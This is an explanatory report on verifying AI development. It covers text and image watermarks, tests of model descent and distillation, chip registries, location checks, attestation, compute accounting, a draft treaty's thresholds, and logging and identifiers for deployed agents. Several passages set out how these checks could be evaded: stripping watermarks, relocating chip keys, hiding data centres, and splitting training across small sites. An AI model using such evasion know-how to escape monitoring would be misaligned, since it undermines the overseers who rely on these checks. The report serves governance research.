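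In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether an outsider without the key could confirm that the watermark exists. The tester asks Claude to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four, and chooses a number that appears just before that word. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, a given number should push Claude towards the same word however the sentence begins.

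A published version of this test found no watermark in ten initial set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov then used an open model to show how the test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked when the same preceding tokens have already occurred. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, it leaves the tested choice unmarked when the model copies a number from the prompt. Whether Claude's software does this is not public.

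In a redesigned test, Claude had to write out a 40-digit number in a new format before it chose a fruit. The share of responses naming Fable's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

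By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked. The variation on Sonnet 5 rose to 47 points, with a pattern much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. An open model with no watermark had shown a variation of 59 points in the same test. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that Fable's responses carry one.

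Anthropic's claim that its watermark can't be traced to a user is even harder to check. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matches the watermark. The text would look the same to an outsider whether or not the company did this, so only an audit of its keys could settle the question.

### Images and video

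Watermarks work much better in images, where a program can alter a great deal of detail without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to find it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a version that Google offers to partners, with the threshold set to allow one false positive per 1,000 unmarked images. It detected 99.98 per cent of marked images after ordinary changes such as compression, added noise or altered colours, and 99.72 per cent after the most severe versions of those changes. The best competing system detected 90.62 and 83.37 per cent respectively.

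These are the developer's own results. Everyday changes are easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports an outside test of OpenAI's use of SynthID. Ali collected 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026, and 200 older photographs from Flickr. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of the AI images and in none of the photographs. Zero false positives in 200 photographs is still compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 1.8 per cent.

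The detection rate was only 18 per cent mostly because many of the images were posted before 25 April, when the first marked images appeared. OpenAI had probably not switched the watermark on before then. Of the 55 AI images posted from that day on, 36 were marked, or 65 per cent. The other 19 may have been made earlier or may have lost their mark. None of the 200 images still had Content Credentials, because X removes these attached records, but 36 still had the watermark.

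OpenAI announced the image watermark in May and extended it to audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). There is much less evidence on video. Google had marked more than 10 billion images and video frames by October 2025, but Gowal and colleagues report detection rates only for still images and describe research on video watermarks as sparse.

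### Testing whether one model comes from another

Because fine-tuning barely changes what a model does, a tester can look for descent in the behaviour of a suspect model.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts to the models. The tester writes a large set of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The suspect model and its alleged parent each generate the next token, and the tester records how often they agree.

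Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because they have all learned the same language. The tester therefore gives the same prompts to several control models that are similar to the alleged parent but have no known connection to the suspect. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the alleged parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control. For example, the suspect might match the alleged parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 400. That difference would typically vary by about 2 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 20 points would be strong evidence of descent.

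Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Of the pairs it flagged as parent and child, 90 to 95 per cent were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the real pairs (its recall). Precision would fall if a regulator searched a large collection in which very few models descended from the one in question. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to frontier models, which are likely to be far larger.

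High agreement also doesn't show which model came first. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same undisclosed parent could resemble each other as closely as a parent and child. Investigators would need release dates or training records to tell these cases apart.

If the tester has both sets of weights, comparing them directly can give much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two independently trained models should have almost no correlation. For two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers, the correlation is typically about 0.00003. Light fine-tuning changes each weight so little that the correlation with the parent stays close to 1. A network's internal units have no fixed order, so the tester may have to work out which units correspond.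 Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so an investigator may need a court order to make this comparison.

A developer can also prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint. Before release, the developer trains the model to give particular answers to a few secret prompts that nobody would type by accident. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably descends from the original. With ten secret prompts, each with an answer drawn at random from 1,000 words, an unrelated model guessing at random would get three or more right about once in 8 million attempts. The developer has to plant the fingerprint before the theft, though, and later training may weaken it. Showing the prompts in court also makes them less useful against the next thief, who can train the model to answer them differently.

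### Traces of distillation

Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning. The student model learns only from the teacher's answers, so comparing their weights reveals no link unless the two share an ancestor. Their outputs may be unusually similar, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can also resemble each other by coincidence.

A watermark in the teacher's answers could provide more specific evidence. If those answers favour green tokens, the student may learn to favour them too, even though nobody added a watermark to the student. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls watermarked text "radioactive" if it leaves such a trace in a model trained on it. A tester with the teacher's key can look for the trace by counting green tokens, much as in the test for marked text.

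A student model should learn a watermark more easily when fewer preceding tokens determine the green list. With one preceding token and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 possible lists, and the common ones recur often in the training data. With four preceding tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible lists, and most never occur twice in the training data. A watermark that depends on several preceding tokens, such as SynthID-Text, is therefore likely to leave a weaker trace in the student.

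Tamim and Khan cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which watermark traces could be removed during distillation. They also point out that inheritance makes ordinary watermark evidence ambiguous, because a marked text might come from the student instead of the teacher. Even a clear trace would not prove that a company had deliberately copied a rival, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text and a developer who collects web pages will train on some of it by accident. The teacher's provider may have records of a customer requesting millions of answers, which may be better evidence of distillation than anything in the student.

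### Developers who do not cooperate

In all the watermark experiments, someone had chosen to add a watermark. If a developer doesn't add one, even a good detector has nothing to find. Open weights cause the same problem even when the original developer is willing to add a watermark. Text watermarks are applied by the software that picks each token, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them with software that leaves the watermark out. Gowal and colleagues list better security for open models as future work.

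Cooperating companies also use separate keys and detectors. OpenAI says its public checker looks only for signals from its own tools, and Anthropic's key can't identify text from any other company's model. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared service that searches for every company's mark. Every available check could therefore miss a text written by an AI model.

Tests of whether one model was derived from another need less help from the developer, since they work on any model that accepts prompts or has public weights. But Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated their test on models whose owners were not trying to defeat it. They warn that an owner who knew how the test worked could disguise the similarities between the models, and they did not try to solve that problem.

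A secret training run could escape all these methods. A model trained from scratch has no parent to compare it with, and a company that keeps the model to itself releases no outputs for anyone to check. Outsiders would have to detect the run from the chips and electricity it uses.

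## Verifying how computing power is used

A large training run needs a great deal of hardware, even if it is secret. Researchers often measure that hardware in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

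Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because they are physical objects, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Anyone can copy a dataset, but very few companies have a factory that can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new AI chips at a handful of sites.

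Koopmanschap and Barten divide the rest of the work into finding existing chips that nobody has declared and checking what declared chips are doing. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less hardware.

### Sales records and registries

Sales records show who bought a chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were as fast as H100s, they could support 34 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

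Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. A compulsory registry could fill this gap by requiring owners to report each chip's location and any transfer. This needs no new technology or access to data centres, but it relies on honest reports from owners and sellers. A registry is most reliable for new chips, because a regulator can compare the reports with a count at the factory, but it can't show what the chips are computing.

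### Inspections, satellites and electricity records

Inspectors can check a registry by visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Countries could start doing this immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence. The difficulty is political, since a government would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that may also process military or commercial secrets. Inspectors also can't visit data centres they don't know about.

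Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. According to figures from Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this power, worldwide |
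|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study with public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. The two conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

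Electricity companies could help by searching their records for customers whose demand stays high and steady day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. A match is a reason to inspect the site, but it doesn't show that the site contains AI chips, let alone that the chips are training a model.

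### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer stored inside it, then sends back the result. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of fibre from the server.

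A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. For example, a chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,700 kilometres away. Even a radio signal travelling at the full speed of light could cover only 1,500 kilometres each way in that time. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area further.

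This check needs an internet connection but no visit, and it reveals only a rough location, so it is less intrusive than an inspection. However, it locates the key rather than the chip itself. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in Tokyo and ship the chip elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) describes a possible extra safeguard, which is so far a proof of concept. A program makes many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and small physical differences between chips change the order in which the parts succeed. The inspector can vary the test each time, which should make it harder to replay an old answer.

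Old chips are a bigger problem. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that secure location checks of this kind did not exist on current hardware in May 2026, and that manufacturers could not add them to many chips already in use. Those chips will remain useful for years.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

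On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026). Before the measure becomes law, Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor who holds them. The March version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including signal-delay checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected audit, so inspections should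 be random or at very short notice.

The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that this software can track processors' locations for US government audits. Basic tracking is therefore clearly possible, but it is less clear how well it would work if an owner tampered with it.

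A related bill would reward people who report illegal chip exports. It passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

Both bills are meant to stop smuggling. A chip that stays in the United States, or in an approved data centre abroad, could be used in any training run without violating the export rules. The Chip Security Act would help build a registry, but enforcing a limit on training would also require evidence of what the chips are doing.

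### Attestation and workload classifiers

Attestation tests whether a machine is genuine and has loaded the software its operator says it has. The machine hashes its firmware and settings as it starts, and the chip signs the hashes with its built-in key. A remote checker then compares the hashes with approved values. Intel already offers a commercial service that collects evidence from a computer's main processor and its Nvidia AI chips. Intel checks the evidence from the processor and sends the rest to Nvidia for checking.

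Customers mainly use attestation to confirm that a cloud company can't read their data, so the company usually has a reason to cooperate. An arms-control inspector, however, would face a government that physically possesses the chip and can use a state's resources to break into it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough for this kind of inspection.

In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed adding stronger mechanisms to AI chips. In the general design, a secure processor sits next to each chip inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner declared, or control which other chips the chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could develop one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but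 installing it would require access to every chip.

A less intrusive method is to guess the type of work from its physical effects on the chip, without reading the model or its data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report that their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall in tests on nine types of chip. Its accuracy fell sharply in the hardest tests with disguised workloads, at worst to below half. Even at 98.2 per cent, it would misjudge about 180 of every 10,000 jobs, so its results are more useful for choosing which jobs to check than for proving a violation. The method also assumes that the measurements are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether timing and memory measurements could show how heavily a chip is working even when inspectors can't trust the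 chip's own reports.

### Recomputing samples of logged work

The strongest test of what a chip has done is to repeat some of its work. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then read the hashes from a random sample of chips, ask the developer for the matching training records, and repeat short pieces of the run to check that they produce those weights. Shavit also wanted regulators to track chip sales, so that nobody could avoid inspection by collecting chips outside the system.

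Signed logs can't show that a developer left something out, but with this design, the hashes of an omitted training run will still be on the chips. Inspectors also don't have to repeat the whole run, because they can check a random sample of the logged pieces. If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one false piece with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

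Inspectors can rule out a forbidden run without accounting for every minute of chip time. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 240 million in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm that more than 71 per cent of those hours went to permitted work, too few remain for the forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It only works if inspectors add up the unexplained hours across all sites, because a developer could divide the run among several data centres.

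Recent designs collect evidence outside the chip, so they don't rely on its firmware. The chips in a data centre send data through optical fibres, and a splitter, a passive device with no software, can divert a little of the light to a recorder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would use splitters to record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The gateway would also block channels an operator could use to smuggle out data. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Installation would require access to the data centre's network but no changes to the chips.

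The hashes let inspectors check later that the operator has handed over the true inputs and outputs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes that inspectors recompute random samples in rooms with no outside network connection, to protect the operator's secrets.

Inspectors who rerun a computation to check it may get a slightly different result, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can vary. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a cheater can hide unauthorised work within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that common programs for running finished models give exactly reproducible outputs if the inspector has the right information about the original computation and the programs avoid certain operations. This finding covers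 running models, not training them, and a large training run involves many more chips working together.

Exact matches also matter for deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even a moderate chance of detection can deter a cheater who needs to stay hidden, as long as that chance multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a country that was caught would lose five times what it had hoped to gain, a detection rate above 20 per cent would be enough. But a country could blame a small mismatch on a technical fault, and no detection rate deters a government willing to break the agreement openly.

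Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require special hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, though they note that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. Both teams assume considerable political will, and both leave the problem of undeclared chips to registries and intelligence work.

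### The monitoring rules in MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combined many of these tools in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries with a technical body to run the monitoring. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
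|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Registration and monitoring in a declared facility |

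The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The prohibition would apply to training runs that are already common. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to submit the training code, data and an estimate of total operations. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

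Each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters above the 16-H100 threshold and move them to declared sites. It would then submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

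Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register. The line is also meant to make forbidden training on unregistered chips too slow to be practical. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. (Scher and colleagues give about one week for 10²², which assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed.)

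### Training spread across many small sites

The five-year figure assumes the developer uses only one small cluster. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces the data they have to send.

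The draft treaty already covers chips that work together over a network, however far apart they are, but such networks are hard to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

Rahman, also at MIRI, built a simulator to see how far such a scheme could go. It predicts that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by training across sites that each stay below every proposed registration threshold. This would cost more than training in one place, and the extra cost grows with the number of sites. The prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 200 times fewer than 10²⁶, and some of the simulator's most important settings come from experiments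 with at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ very uncertain.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its definition, so that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register. This closes a gap for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Under the new limit, a hidden network would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. The cost would almost double according to MIRI's announcement, or rise by about 50 per cent for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations according to Rahman's later paper. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost, since each one needs equipment, staff and visits from technicians who might report it.

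Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
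| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and no measure rates "high" against a state. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a slightly more optimistic assessment of monitoring internet traffic. It suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, but acknowledges that a skilled adversary might disguise them.

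*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a more sweeping objection from Mueller, who describes AI computing power as "just distributed computing". On this view, regulators could govern it only by controlling computers in general, which is unrealistic. That seems too pessimistic for now, because large training runs still depend on specialised chips from very few factories, and a distributed run needs more of them than a centralised one. The objection will become stronger if ordinary computers become powerful enough to train dangerous models.

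### Why fixed thresholds weaken

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold. Here is what each rate would do to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

| | Operations, sixfold gain a year | H100s for 100 days | Operations, threefold gain a year | H100s for 100 days |
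|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

A rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations would miss an equally capable model almost immediately. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 already fell below that figure. The run would also become harder to detect, because satellites are much less reliable below 10,000 H100s. It would fit on that many chips after about seven months at the sixfold rate, or about a year at the threefold rate.

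Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but this would quickly become impractical because they would have to watch many more sites. To offset a sixfold annual gain, the 16-H100 registration threshold would have to fall to fewer than three chips after one year and less than half a chip after two. By then the rule would cover many ordinary workstations.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on more efficient training methods as well as training itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumed in the simulations of distributed training that the agreement would slow software gains to 50 per cent a year. The registration threshold would then need to fall only to about seven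 chips after two years. Slowing software gains would make the thresholds last much longer, but it depends on policing research, which leaves far fewer physical traces than data centres do.

Another response is to regulate models by what they can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests on the finished model come too late for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from existing. Computing power is a crude substitute, but regulators can measure it in advance.

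*The Closing Window* considers more limited fixes, such as memory limits and a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, and proposes relying on intelligence agencies if those fail. Any such system needs a way to change its rules quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If efficiency kept improving, the two governments would have to keep agreeing to stricter limits.

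## Logs, agent identifiers and monitors for running systems

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds for training compute, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations, place no duties on inference, the work a model does each time someone uses it. Yet a developer can get much better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use tools. To find out what a model does in use, somebody has to record it while it runs.

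### One task as a trace

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. A worker asks the agent to refund an order if the goods arrived broken. A complete trace of the task might look like this:

| Time | Event | Version or permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Worker 118 makes the request | Agent version 3.2, acting for worker 118 | Task starts |
| 10:00:01 | Model call | Exact name of the model that answered | Model asks to see the order |
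| 10:00:04 | Tool call: look up order 4471 | May read orders | Photo of a broken lamp, price £60 |
| 10:00:06 | Model call | Same model | Model asks to refund £60 |
| 10:00:07 | Request for approval | Refunds above £50 need a manager | Manager 12 approves at 10:03:20 |
| 10:03:21 | Tool call: pay refund | May refund up to £100 | Payment company confirms |

Engineers call each timed step a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains. Every span records which step it belongs to, so if a payment went to the wrong person, an investigator could trace it back through the approval and the model call to the order that led to it.

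OpenTelemetry, an open standard that programmers already use for ordinary software, sets common names for the details in AI spans (records of individual operations), so one company's tools can read another's logs. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that produced the response.

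The standard record of a tool call is less detailed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an ID for the call, but makes the inputs and results optional. By default, the shop's log would show that the agent used the refund tool, but not whom it paid or how much. The conventions list no tool-call field for the permission used or for human approval. The shop could add its own fields, though other companies' software might not be able to interpret them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that audit-trail systems for agents do record identity, authorisation and delegation.

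The conventions are also unfinished. They now cover workflows and MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, but *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper from November, still listed their official status as "Development". *NovaFabric* (2026) found no numbered release by 28 August and noted that the field for the model's provider had been renamed. An investigator who compares logs from different months may have to work out which version each log follows.

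Even a correctly filled field may name the wrong company. Many companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI's, so the logging software may record "openai" when another company's model gave the answer. OpenTelemetry warns of this and suggests checking the model's name and the server's address.

A technically successful step can also be a mistake. The payment company would confirm a refund to the wrong customer just as it would a correct one. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that an error may surface long after its cause. For example, an outdated memory that an agent reads at step 3 can make the task fail at step 18. If several agents share a task, each may keep its own log, and somebody has to combine the logs to follow the request. Companies can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, but this text doesn't always reflect how the model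 reached its decision.

### Identifying agents

A trace is much less useful if nobody can tell which agent acted or for whom. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. With an identifier, others can tell that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Chan and colleagues describe identifiers as a more general form of watermark because they can accompany everything an agent does, including its use of outside tools. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that identifiers also show which developer is accountable.

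Many agents now work under a person's identity. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents. In the shop's case, the payment company's log would then show that worker 118 had issued the refund, and nobody could tell from that log whether the worker or the agent did it. Long-lived access keys cause a similar problem, since anyone who obtains a key can use it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, with narrow permissions that expire quickly.

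NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is working on practical guidance. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. A permanent identifier would let an investigator connect an agent's actions over months, but it would also make the agent's user easier to track. An identifier that lasts for one task is more private, but it requires a registry that records which agent held it.

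The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE plans a demonstration project but is still asking for comments on its scope and has not yet settled on a standard.

Technology companies are already building registries for agents inside businesses, where an employer can require staff to register them. Consumer agents are harder to register, because a website has little control over what its visitors run and may be unable to distinguish an agent from the person whose password it uses. Agents that run on people's own computers are also difficult to list centrally.

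Even inside a company, developers may skip registration. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) propose software that scans a company's existing logs for AI systems missing from its register and adds them automatically. This could catch a project that staff forgot to declare, but not one that sends no data to the logging services, which is probably how someone would set up a project they wanted to hide.

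NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests get used to clicking "allow" without thinking. The trace would still record that manager 12 approved the refund, even if the manager never looked at the photo. One remedy is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of every step.

### Who holds the records

No single party holds everything. In the shop's case, the records would probably be split like this:

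| Record | Who holds it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the whole task | The shop or its logging supplier | The shop's technical staff |
| Requests to the model and its replies | The model's provider, for a limited time; the shop, if it saves them | Each holder's authorised staff |
| Number of tokens used | The provider and the shop | Both |
| Payment | The payment company | The payment company and the shop |
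| Agent's identity and permissions | The shop or its identity supplier | The shop's administrators |

Providers delete some of these records within months. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and customers can choose to have none kept, according to documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026. Google kept its equivalent for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If an investigation began six months after an incident, the provider's copy might be gone.

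These records don't normally go to regulators or independent researchers, though suppliers sell ways to prepare them for outside review. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which hashes traces and organizes them as evidence of compliance. As with any hashed log, the business running the system still decides which events to record.

Comparing records from different holders is more convincing than relying on one holder's records. If the shop deleted the refund from its trace, the payment company would still have a record of the payment. This works only for actions that reach another organisation's systems, so an AI company's internal use of its own agents may leave no second record.

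### What is already in commercial use

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use. Six monitor, seven verify and seven enforce rules. Ansari based the ratings on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. A mechanism got the top rating if at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
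|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Token counts, customer accounts, rate limits, output filters, procedures for cutting off a customer |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| About five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an output |
| Only a concept | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

These are largely one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two.

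Fifteen out of twenty sounds impressive, but companies built most of these products to bill customers, prevent abuse and keep services running. They work well for those purposes without giving outsiders any proof. Four of the fifteen are in Ansari's "verification" category, and even these mostly require trust in the company:

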